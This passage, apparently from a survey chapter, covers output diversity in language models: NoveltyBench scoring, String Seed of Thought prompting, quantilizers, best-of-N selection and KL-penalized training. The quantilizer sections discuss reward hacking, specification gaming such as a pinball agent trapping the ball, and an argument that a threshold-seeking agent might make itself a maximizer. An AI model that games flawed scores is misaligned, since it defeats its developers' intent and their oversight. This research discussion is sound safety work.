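They also show that demonstrations may not be enough to learn a sampling rule. Suppose there are infinitely many questions and every answer to every question is correct. The learner can then answer correctly without any data, but it can't learn how often the expert would give each answer to a new question, because the expert's habits may differ from one question to the next. A developer who wants a particular spread of answers has to specify it or make assumptions about the expert.

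Joshi and colleagues also consider a learner that gives k answers to each question and succeeds if at least one is correct. With correct demonstrations, the limit on mistakes falls from log₂|R| to logₖ₊₁|R|. For example, with 1,000 rules and nine answers per question, the learner gets all nine wrong on at most three questions.

Allowing more than one answer helps more when the expert is unreliable. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that if the learner may give two or more answers, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with 1/ε, not 1/ε², even if the expert makes mistakes. Suppose one of two answers is correct and the expert gives it 52 per cent of the time. A learner limited to one answer needs about 2,400 demonstrations to distinguish this from an even split at the usual 95 per cent level, while a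 learner allowed two can give both.

As with conformal sets, however, one acceptable answer is enough, so the extra answers guard against error rather than give the user a choice.

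## NoveltyBench: counting distinct answers instead of distinct wordings

As the bakery names showed, a uniform rule over strings favours ideas with many wordings. If one idea for a story has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the first gets about 99 per cent of the probability, and someone who asks ten times has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the second. A uniform rule over ideas gives each idea a probability of one half, which raises that chance to 99.9 per cent. It also makes each wording of the second idea 100 times as likely as each wording of the first, which is harmless if users care about the idea and not the wording.

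Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, introduced a benchmark, or standard test, that counts ideas in this way.

### What counts as a new answer

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, in four groups:

- **Random choices**, such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die.
- **Facts with several correct answers**, such as a capital city in Africa.
- **Creative writing**, such as a riddle.
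- **Opinions**, such as the best car to buy in 2023.

The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected prompts that seemed to allow different answers, and its choices matched human labels on 85 per cent of a sample. Some of the selections are doubtful. For example, one user asked for an introduction to "audit" as a research method in social science, and may have wanted one clear explanation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds that the benchmark's prompts are simple and often lead to short answers with little room for variation.

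The benchmark counts functional classes. Two responses belong to different classes if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. When asked to name a grey filly, GPT-4o suggested both "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist", which are essentially two spellings of the same name.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this definition and trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on 1,000 of them to predict the labels. On the remaining 100 pairs, its accuracy was 79 per cent according to the paper's main text and 71 per cent according to the appendix. Standard measures of textual similarity did worse.

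NoveltyBench scores a model by sorting ten responses to the same prompt into classes. It takes the responses in order, compares each with a randomly chosen member of every existing class, and adds it to the first class that matches. A response that matches none starts a new class. The model's score is the number of classes, averaged over prompts.

Errors in the classifier can distort this count and make models seem to differ less in diversity than they do. Suppose the classifier misjudges one pair in five, independently. A model that expresses a single idea in ten ways would score about 2 instead of 1, while a model with ten different ideas would score about 5.5 instead of 10. Some models score above 5.5, so the real errors don't follow this pattern exactly.

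### Giving credit only for new ideas

The count ignores quality, so Zhang and colleagues also compute a utility score. They imagine a user who looks at one response at a time and, after each, asks for another with probability p, which they call patience and set at 0.8. The user therefore sees the second response with probability 0.8, the third with probability 0.64, and so on. Each response has a quality score u from 1 to 10, which comes from a reward model, but it earns credit only if it starts a new class:

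utility = Σ p^(i−1) · newᵢ · uᵢ / Σ p^(i−1)

Here newᵢ is 1 if response i starts a new class and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over all the responses. For four bakery names, the calculation looks like this:

| Name | Quality | Weight | New idea? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising Loaf | 9 | 1 | yes | 9 |
| The Rising Loaf | 9 | 0.8 | no | 0 |
| Flour & Salt | 8 | 0.64 | yes | 5.12 |
| Second Oven | 8 | 0.512 | yes | 4.10 |
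| Total | | 2.952 | | 18.22 |

The utility is 18.22 / 2.952, or about 6.2. A model that answered "Rising Loaf" four times would get 9 / 2.952, or about 3.0.

This formula has no cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Four different names of quality 4, none of which the baker could use, would have a utility of 4 and beat one excellent name repeated four times. The score also depends oddly on order. If a model tells a joke badly and then tells the same joke well, the second version adds nothing, because only the first response in each class counts.

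### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models in early 2025. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's token probabilities unchanged (lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens). These are some of the results as first published:

| Model | Classes in ten responses | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.20 | 3.39 |
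| Gemma 2 27B | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.65 | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 2.36 |

The class counts are probably one too high. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a British government version of the test, measured 2.62 classes for GPT-4o mini in December 2025 and lists the paper's figure as 2.65, not 3.65. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports 2.65, along with 7.35 for a Llama 3.1 model trained for variety. If the same correction applies to every model, the ranking stays the same.

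Larger models in a family tended to produce fewer classes than smaller ones. Llama 3.2 1B produced the most classes of all, but it had the lowest utility of the five Llama models tested because many of its ideas were poor.

More recent scores come from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, who use the same definition of a class but different prompts, and have a language model sort the ten responses. They kept only prompts to which a model had given varied answers in a trial run. Without any memory of earlier conversations, the models scored as follows:

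| Model | Classes in ten responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.56 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 3.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.82 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.30 |

The two tables are not directly comparable. In the second, GPT-6 Sol produced more classes than Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, but the difference was less than one class, so newer models have not solved the problem.

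A count of classes also doesn't measure how evenly a model uses them. Ten responses split nine to one make two classes, and so do ten split five to five. Tan and colleagues therefore also report entropy, which is −Σ q · log₂ q, where q is each class's share of the responses. It is 0.47 bits for the nine-to-one split and 1 bit for the even one. GPT-6 Sol averaged 1.46 bits, slightly less than the entropy of three equally common classes.

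To compare the models with people, eight of the NoveltyBench researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written. Together they gave more varied answers than the three leading models did in eight attempts. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses the paper prints. One of the eight cars was a 2025 model, which added variety but didn't answer the question.

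### Counting only valid answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, exclude such answers. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is

(number of different meanings among the valid outputs) / (number of all outputs)

This can reverse a ranking based on raw diversity. Suppose two models each suggest ten bakery names. The base model's names represent ten different ideas, but seven of the names are taken, leaving three usable ones. The trained model's names are all available and represent six different ideas.

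| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | 10 | 6 |
| Valid names | 3 | 10 |
| Different ideas among the valid names | 3 | 6 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Different ideas per valid name | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The base model produces more distinct names, but the trained model produces twice as many that the baker can use. The last row also shows that training made the valid names more repetitive, but it raised the share of valid names enough to outweigh the repetition.

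Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in programs, where they could check validity and meaning without a judge. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that describe a program's input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all test inputs.

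The researchers compared models trained only to imitate good answers with models that had also had reinforcement learning. They report each difference in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Validity | +3.19 |
| Raw diversity, measured by a neural network | −2.29 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 |
| Diversity of meaning among valid programs only | −3.12 |

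Reinforcement learning appears to reduce variety if we look only at the second row, and to increase it if we look only at the third. The third row is the relevant one for a user who samples a fixed number of programs and discards the failures. If the starting model already wrote valid programs nearly every time, training could improve validity only slightly, and greater repetition would lower effective diversity too.

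Larger models had slightly higher effective diversity than smaller ones but tended to do worse on NoveltyBench's raw count. Small models produced more unique valid programs per parameter, which could make them cheaper for generating large amounts of training data.

The results for programs are weakened because most of the comparisons use a version of the measure that gives a valid program paired with an invalid one the full score of 1. Two valid programs with different meanings also score 1, while two invalid programs, or two valid ones with the same meaning, score 0. If 16 of 32 programs are valid but all identical, the average is 0.52. If eight are valid and all different, it is only 0.44, although the user gets eight different useful programs instead of one. This flaw does not affect the comparison among valid programs. The formula for stories does not have it either, since it multiplies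 the difference between two stories by the quality of each. Reinforcement learning also increased effective diversity for stories, although a language model judged both quality and similarity.

### String Seed of Thought: randomness by prompting

Users can also change the prompt to get more variety. Zhang and colleagues found that telling a model to be original helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer while the earlier ones remained in the conversation worked much better, and brought all three models they tested roughly to the level of the eight people. But the model has to write these answers in sequence, and each new user's conversation still starts with the most common answer.

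Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, describe a prompt that works on independent requests. They instruct the model to write a random string and then use it to choose its answer. In most cases the model adds up the characters' numerical codes, divides by the number of options, and uses the remainder to choose. For example, the characters of "k7Qz" have the codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by three leaves a remainder of 2. If the remainders 0, 1 and 2 stand for the rising loaf, "Flour & Salt" and "Second Oven", the model answers "Second Oven".

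A model's "random" strings are not really random, but adding up many characters evens out the bias. Misaki and Akiba prove that if the characters are independent, the distance between the resulting choice and a uniform one is at most

(√(M − 1) / 2) · (2d₁) · (2d₂) · … · (2dₙ)

Here M is the number of options, and dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the remainder from character i and the uniform distribution, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With three options and a distance of 0.25 for every character, each character halves the bound, and ten characters bring it below 0.001. If the distance is 0.5 or more for every character, a longer string does not improve the bound.

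The researchers tested five models on choices with stated probabilities, with 100 answers per test and ten repetitions. They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions. The table gives it in thousandths for DeepSeek-R1:

| Task | Ordinary prompt | String Seed of Thought | Computer's random number generator |
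|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Coin with 30% heads | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, equally likely | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Nine options, one with 36% | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's error on the biased coin was 117.28 in every repetition, which is exactly the error from always answering "tails". String Seed of Thought reduced the error to 9.6.

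Misaki and Akiba then used NoveltyBench to test open-ended requests, sampling eight responses per prompt from DeepSeek-R1. On the 100 prompts written by researchers, the string raised the number of classes from 4.70 to 6.19. On the WildChat prompts, it raised the number of classes from 3.39 to 5.25 and utility from 4.08 to 4.86. The ordinary prompt also asked for diverse answers, so the gain came from the string and not just from the request for variety. On the researchers' prompts, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 produced fewer classes than the string did (5.57) but slightly higher utility (6.03 compared with 5.92).

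On most of these prompts, the model listed possible answers and used the string to pick one. If the listed answers are different ideas, this is close to a uniform rule, but only over the ideas on the list. For creative writing, the model more often built a template and used parts of the string to fill in separate details. The method adds no check that the chosen answer is acceptable. It also requires a model that can do the arithmetic, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail. Even a larger model can make biased choices if it uses only the first character of the string.

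### Where one class ends and another begins

Whether two responses are equivalent depends on what the user wants them for. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are the same to someone looking for a plot, but not to a writer looking for names. Shypula and colleagues count two programs as having the same meaning if they always return the same output, even if one takes a second and the other an hour. Jain and colleagues use their eight kinds of request to decide which differences count, but two users can send the same request for different reasons.

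Judgements about pairs may also fail to form classes, because classes require equivalence to be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. "Rising Loaf" may be close enough to "Rising Sun Loaf", and "Rising Sun Loaf" to "Rising Sun", while "Rising Loaf" is not close enough to "Rising Sun". If "Rising Loaf" and "Rising Sun" come first, NoveltyBench's procedure finds two classes. If "Rising Loaf" and "Rising Sun Loaf" come first, it groups them together, then finds one class or two depending on which of them it compares with "Rising Sun".

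*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which groups answers by meaning to estimate how unsure a model is, acknowledges that for this reason its groups can depend on the order in which answers are compared. It found that the order rarely mattered because most of its cases were clear. Stories and designs probably have more borderline cases than factual answers.

A graded measure of similarity, like the one Shypula and colleagues use for stories, can measure breadth without classes. A uniform rule over ideas still needs them, because each idea's probability depends on how many ideas there are. If a judge counts "Rising Loaf" and "The Rising Loaf" as two ideas instead of one, their combined share rises from one third to one half.

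### Variety for one user and for many

A person who asks once sees one answer, so the breadth of the model's distribution only becomes visible when many people ask. Suppose three bakers in the same town each ask for a name. If the model always answers "Rising Loaf", they all get the same name. The chance that they get three different ideas is about 6 per cent under the filtered distribution and 22 per cent under the uniform rule over ideas.

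Using different models may not add much variety. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each where possible. When asked to name a tree, they said "oak" 95 per cent of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Because each answer was a single word, Parikh could count matching words without a judge to group them into classes.

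A model can also answer differently from other models but give its own users no variety. Most models named an apple when asked for a fruit, but Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" all eight times. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person asked repeatedly for the best car will likewise probably give the same answer each time, while a group will name many cars. A developer could make a model consistent for each user but varied across users, for instance by giving it a different random string for each user and reusing that string for all of the user's requests. Misaki and Akiba found that random strings from outside the model also improved its choices, though they didn't test this use.

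Memory of earlier conversations, which many assistants now have, reduces the variety each user sees. Tan and colleagues tested five memory systems with preferences from real conversations. Their requests were for something in the same category as a stored preference but for a different situation, where the user might well want something else. For example, a user who had preferred Python for one kind of program might need a language for another. On average, the systems reduced the number of classes by 25 per cent. The share of requests for which all ten responses fell into one class rose from about 6 per cent to 34 per cent. Answers might still vary across users, because their memories differ, but the study did not measure that.

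## Quantilizers: sampling from the top fraction of a trusted distribution

A reward model is least reliable on unusual responses, because its training included few like them. If a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score may be badly wrong. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit the harm from such errors. A quantilizer takes the options that a trusted source would produce, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

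### How a quantilizer chooses

The trusted source is called the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. For a language model, the natural choice is the base model. Given a fraction q, the quantilizer then works as follows:

1. It ranks the options by score.
2. It keeps options from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last option would exceed q, only part of its probability counts.
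3. It samples from the kept options in proportion to the probability that counted.

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among options the base distribution produces.

In the bakery example, a reward model that has no information about the business register might rank "Golden Crust" first and "Rising Loaf" second. Their base probabilities are 0.25 and 0.30, so a quantilizer with q = 0.55 keeps only these two. It offers "Golden Crust", which is already taken, 45 per cent of the time. This is slightly worse than the base model, which offers a taken name 40 per cent of the time, but far better than a maximizer, which would offer "Golden Crust" every time.

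### Why harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q

Let P(y) be the base probability of a response and Q(y) its probability under the quantilizer. Let c(y) be any harm, zero or greater, that the score may overlook. Dropped responses have Q(y) = 0, and kept ones have at most P(y)/q, so Q(y) ≤ P(y)/q for every response. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up gives

Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(y) · c(y)

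The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof holds even if no one knows what the harm is or can detect it.

For example, if 1 in 10,000 base responses contains a dangerous mistake, a quantilizer with q = 1% produces such a response at most 1 time in 100. It reaches this limit only if all the dangerous responses score in the top 1%. If the score is unrelated to whether a response is dangerous, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

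Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same worst-case limit achieves a higher expected score. To respect the limit for every possible harm, a strategy can't give any response more than 1/q times its base probability, since all the harm might lie in that one response. The expected score is highest when the top-scoring responses get this maximum probability, as they do in a quantilizer. By contrast, Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that an algorithm that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour has no such limit.

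### Drawing N responses

A developer can't list every response a language model might write, but can draw N responses, rank them, and choose one at random from the top qN. With N = 1,000 and q = 1%, the developer chooses from the top ten. If the model writes a dangerous response with probability p, the chance of choosing one is still at most p/q, because the N draws contain Np dangerous responses on average and each has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being chosen.

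The more common method, best-of-N, always takes the single highest-scoring response. By the same reasoning, its limit is Np, which grows with every extra draw. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) observes that best-of-N has no fixed target distribution and moves further from the base model as N increases. The table shows the worst case, in which 1 in 10,000 base responses is dangerous and the dangerous ones always score highest:

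| Responses drawn | Best-of-N | Random choice from the top 1% | Random choice from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

With enough draws, best-of-N gives nearly the same answer every time, while a quantilizer still samples from the whole top fraction, drawing each response in proportion to its probability under the base model.

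### How best-of-N gets worse with more responses

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. So when extra draws make the chosen responses worse, the cause is errors in the reward model's ranking.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on problems with known answers. They had Llama 3.2 3B write up to 512 responses to each problem and let a reward model choose. They also tried a remedy, a "caution" penalty for unusual responses. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and a response loses points when the prediction is poor. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

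| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, drawing more responses eventually eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. On both harder tests, the best method at N = 512 chose the most familiar-looking response, regardless of the reward model's score. This supports the idea behind quantilizers, that typical responses are safer than extreme ones when the score is a poor guide to quality. In one case, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses to a word problem was a long, orderly solution that halved the wrong number. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place.

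The decline can begin much earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16. The preference data in that study had 25 per cent label noise, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree.

Best-of-N is vulnerable partly because it raises the score so effectively. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculates the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence from the base model. Best-of-N came close to this limit in tests on safety and summarization, while three common training algorithms fell well short. The paper also proves that the loss from using a wrong reward grows exponentially with the size of the error, and as the KL penalty weakens.

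### Tests of softer selection

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) tested a close relative of quantilizing called Soft Best-of-n. It draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 every draw is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^λ times as likely as under the base model, just as a quantilizer makes no response more than 1/q times as likely. Unlike a quantilizer, the method has no cut-off, so even the worst draw can be picked.

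Khalaf and colleagues prove that as best-of-n and several related methods select more strongly, true quality changes direction at most once. If it rises and then falls, a developer who has some true scores can find the peak.

In their main test, a small model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. The researchers made the score accurate except in the top 5 per cent, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more draws, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10 per cent higher true quality than best-of-n. This test favoured soft selection because the errors were all at the top and the researchers used true scores to set λ. They also trained reward models on noisy preferences and tested them on 800 prompts. A well-chosen λ again avoided the decline, but where a reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model's scores.

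Carey tested quantilizers outside language, in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They did better than a maximizer at the intended task in all three cases, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations in only one, a hopping robot. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. A guarantee against very bad results doesn't rule out a disappointing average, and a trained network only approximates a true quantilizer.

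### A percentile is not a standard

A quantilizer's boundary is relative: it keeps the top 10 per cent whether the responses are excellent or terrible. Even a perfect ranking doesn't solve this. If a is the share of base responses that are acceptable, then

share of outputs that are acceptable = min(1, a/q)

share of the acceptable set that remains available = min(1, q/a)

where the second share weights responses by their base probability. With q = 10%, the results are:

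| Acceptable base responses | Acceptable outputs | Acceptable set still available |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 11% |

On a hard request, four in five of the quantilizer's outputs are unacceptable. On an easy one, it discards eight ninths of the good responses, which doesn't benefit a user who wants variety. It matches the filtered distribution only when q, the fraction it keeps, equals a, the fraction of the trusted distribution that is acceptable, and a differs from one request to the next.

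Best-of-N is relative too, and may return the least bad of 32 bad responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace this to reward models that learn only from comparisons between responses. Their solution is to let labellers reject every response on offer. The reward model then learns scores R that fit

probability of choosing response i = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(Rⱼ))

where the sum covers all the responses on offer and the 1 stands for rejecting them all. A score above zero means that labellers are more likely to choose the response than to reject everything. Zero is thus an absolute boundary, and it adapts to the request because labellers can be stricter about facts than about stories.

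Rho and Lee tested this on a small model that continued film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. Under best-of-N, the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model approved rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even as average quality improved. The top-scoring response is more likely to be overrated when it is picked from a larger set, so Rho and Lee raised the cut-off from 0.26 for four draws to 0.75 for 32. With a check after 16 draws and another after 32, the number of unacceptable responses approved fell to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. A higher cut-off also rejects some good responses, so it suits a service that can pass the request to a person when no response qualifies.

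If only 1 in 1,000 base responses passes an absolute cut-off, sampling from those that pass can make a hidden harm up to 1,000 times as likely. A developer can combine this cut-off with a fractional one by choosing at random among the responses that pass, and declining to answer if fewer than a fraction q of the draws pass. No response then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and easy requests keep their full variety of acceptable responses.

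### When the base distribution is not safe

The guarantee limits the rate of harm to 1/q times the base model's rate, so it is worthless if that rate is high. With q = 1%, a base rate of 2% gives a limit of 200%. The developer also has to know the base rate for the kind of request in question. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need to sample about 30,000 responses and find none harmful.

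Hidden benefits can mask hidden harms in the base distribution's average. If half the base options do great unseen good and half do equally great unseen harm, the average unseen effect is zero, but the top-scoring options might all be harmful. *When to use quantilization* argues that if unseen effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. It considers this assumption apt for a fully general, autonomous task, where actions may have far-reaching consequences. The quantilizer's guarantee is better suited to narrower tasks, such as suggesting a shop name.

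Repeated choices also weaken the limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that chose each token separately could make a particular 20-token sentence about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. Choosing once among complete responses at the same q would at most double the sentence's probability. But if a harm requires two particular responses in separate conversations, quantilizing whole responses can still make the harm 1/q² times as likely.

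### Can a satisficer become a maximizer?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent may still go to extremes when it only has to reach a threshold, like Simon's aspiration level. It can use any effective means to reach the threshold, and one very effective means is to turn itself into a maximizer. For example, if a bakery's purchasing agent must make sure that there are at least 100 bags of flour, ordering 10,000 satisfies the instruction and guards against late deliveries.

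One reply is to aim for an interval, such as 100 to 120 bags, so that an agent that orders without limit misses the target. The interval has to apply to the actual outcome, not just the average, because an even gamble between no bags and 220 averages 110. Even then, an agent that tries to be as certain as possible of staying within the interval might go to extremes, such as preventing anyone from using the flour.

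MIRI instead replies that building a maximizer may be a good way to reach a threshold but not to sample from the top fraction of ordinary actions. A quantilizer will almost never build one if the base distribution almost never includes that action.

Armstrong's argument has little relevance to a program that draws 100 bakery names and picks one, because the program can't rewrite itself or act on the world. But training can produce a milder version of the problem. If a judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the pass mark is 0.7, a response that deserves 0.8 passes 84 per cent of the time, and one that deserves 0.9 passes 98 per cent of the time. A model that learns to maximize its pass rate will therefore favour the highest-scoring responses, even though the developer asked only for good enough ones.

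An upper limit on the score would remove that incentive, but for a shop name it would also exclude the best suggestions. A limit makes more sense where very high scores are suspicious, as in Khalaf and colleagues' test, where the score was misleading only in the top 5 per cent. If the single response is a program or a plan that an agent will carry out, Armstrong's argument applies in full, because the text can start a maximizer.

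## Keeping the base model's proportions among responses that pass

A quantilizer keeps a fixed fraction of the base model's responses because it has no test for which of them are good enough. With a verifier, a developer can keep exactly the responses that pass. Kruszewski and colleagues propose this filtered distribution as an explicit target for training. For each request,

target(y) = base(y) · v(y) / Z

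where v(y) is 1 if response y passes and 0 if it fails. Z is the share of the base model's responses that pass, which is 0.60 for the bakery.

A developer who can run the verifier on every request could sample from this distribution without training, by drawing responses from the base model until one passes. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is 1.7 for a bakery name but 1,000 for a proof that the base model gets right once in 1,000 attempts. Training is worthwhile if it makes those repeated attempts unnecessary, or if no verifier is available after deployment.

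### Why no passing distribution is closer to the base model

Dymetman gives a short proof that the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of all distributions that always pass. Let Q be any distribution that gives probability only to passing responses. For each of these, base(y) = Z · target(y), so

KL(Q ‖ base) = Σ Q(y) · log( Q(y) / (Z · target(y)) ) = KL(Q ‖ target) + log(1/Z)

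The last term is the same for every Q, and the term before it is zero only when Q is the target. For the bakery, log(1/0.60) is 0.51. The uniform rule over strings is 0.20 from the filtered distribution, so it is 0.71 from the base model, as in the opening example. Any departure from the base model's proportions adds to the distance, even one that gives users more variety.

### What a KL penalty aims for

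On paper, reward training with a KL penalty approaches the filtered distribution as the penalty's strength, β, shrinks towards zero. With a pass/fail reward, the share of responses that pass under the best possible result is

Z · e^(1/β) / (Z · e^(1/β) + 1 − Z)

β alone does not determine the pass rate. For 90 per cent of responses to pass, β must be 0.23 if a tenth of the base model's responses pass and 0.45 if half do. If 90 per cent already pass, the model needs no change. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a pass rate and calculating β from it. Because Z differs between requests, a developer who uses one β for a whole training set sets a different target pass rate for each request.

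Maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the model to this best result. Training cannot minimize the reverse KL divergence to the filtered distribution instead, because it is infinite for any model that can produce a failing response, as every standard language model can.

Even the best result under the penalty has this problem. With β at 0.1, it produces a taken bakery name about 3 times in 100,000. The forward KL from the filtered distribution to this result is only 0.00003, but the reverse KL is still infinite.

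### How a smaller penalty can favour a narrower model

The penalty leads to the filtered distribution only if training can reach every possible distribution. Dymetman illustrates this problem using an example with five possible outputs, of which the first three pass. Their base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so an output sampled from the base model passes half the time.

The table compares four distributions. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The score is the share of responses that pass minus β times the KL divergence from the base model.

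| Probabilities of the five outputs | Share that passes | Distance from filtered | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.05 | Score, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered: 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Near copy: 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided: 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
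| One output: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

The filtered distribution has the highest score in every column. But if the model can reach only the other three, the near copy scores highest with β at 0.1. Below about 0.064, the lopsided distribution scores higher than the near copy, because its extra 5 percentage points of passing outputs outweigh its much larger departure from the base model. With β at 0.01, the distribution that always gives the same output scores highest. Reducing the penalty to get closer to the filtered distribution has therefore moved the model further away from it.

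### Why a model may be unable to represent the target

A language model writes one token at a time, so to match the filtered distribution it has to adjust each token's probability for what may follow:

target(token) = base(token) · P(pass if this token comes next) / P(pass before choosing it)

For example, suppose the base model begins a bakery name with "The" 30 per cent of the time. Half of those names pass, compared with 60 per cent of all names, so the filtered probability of "The" is 0.30 × 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.25. The model's probabilities for the first word must therefore already reflect the business register. In a proof, its probabilities at every step would have to reflect how often the base model would finish correctly from there, which isn't necessary if the model only repeats one memorized proof.

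Dymetman tests the idea on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. Unlike the base model, the trained model predicts each token from only the previous one, so it cannot reliably make the third token match the first unless the middle one matches too.

Training put 97 per cent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and on 000 alone when β was 0.1. The filtered distribution gives about 49 per cent to the six passing sequences that training left with almost none. The same pattern appeared with eight base models.

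The limited model could have matched the filtered distribution much more closely, but only by failing more often. The version with the lowest forward KL passed just 39 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the base model. A developer with such a model must trade a higher pass rate against covering more of the acceptable set.

Real language models don't have this handicap, because they can look back at the whole text. But when Dymetman removed it by letting the model see both earlier tokens, training still collapsed when β was small. The model could now represent the target, but early training pushed it so strongly towards passing outputs that it settled on a single sequence before reaching the target. Starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty reduced the collapse considerably. Dymetman presents the link between small penalties and collapse as a likely tendency, not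 a theorem about all models.

### How random noise erodes the proportions

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe another way the proportions can change, even if the model can represent any distribution. They prove that an ideal training step with a pass/fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, which preserves the proportions. But real training estimates each step from a batch of samples, and random errors in the estimate can change them.

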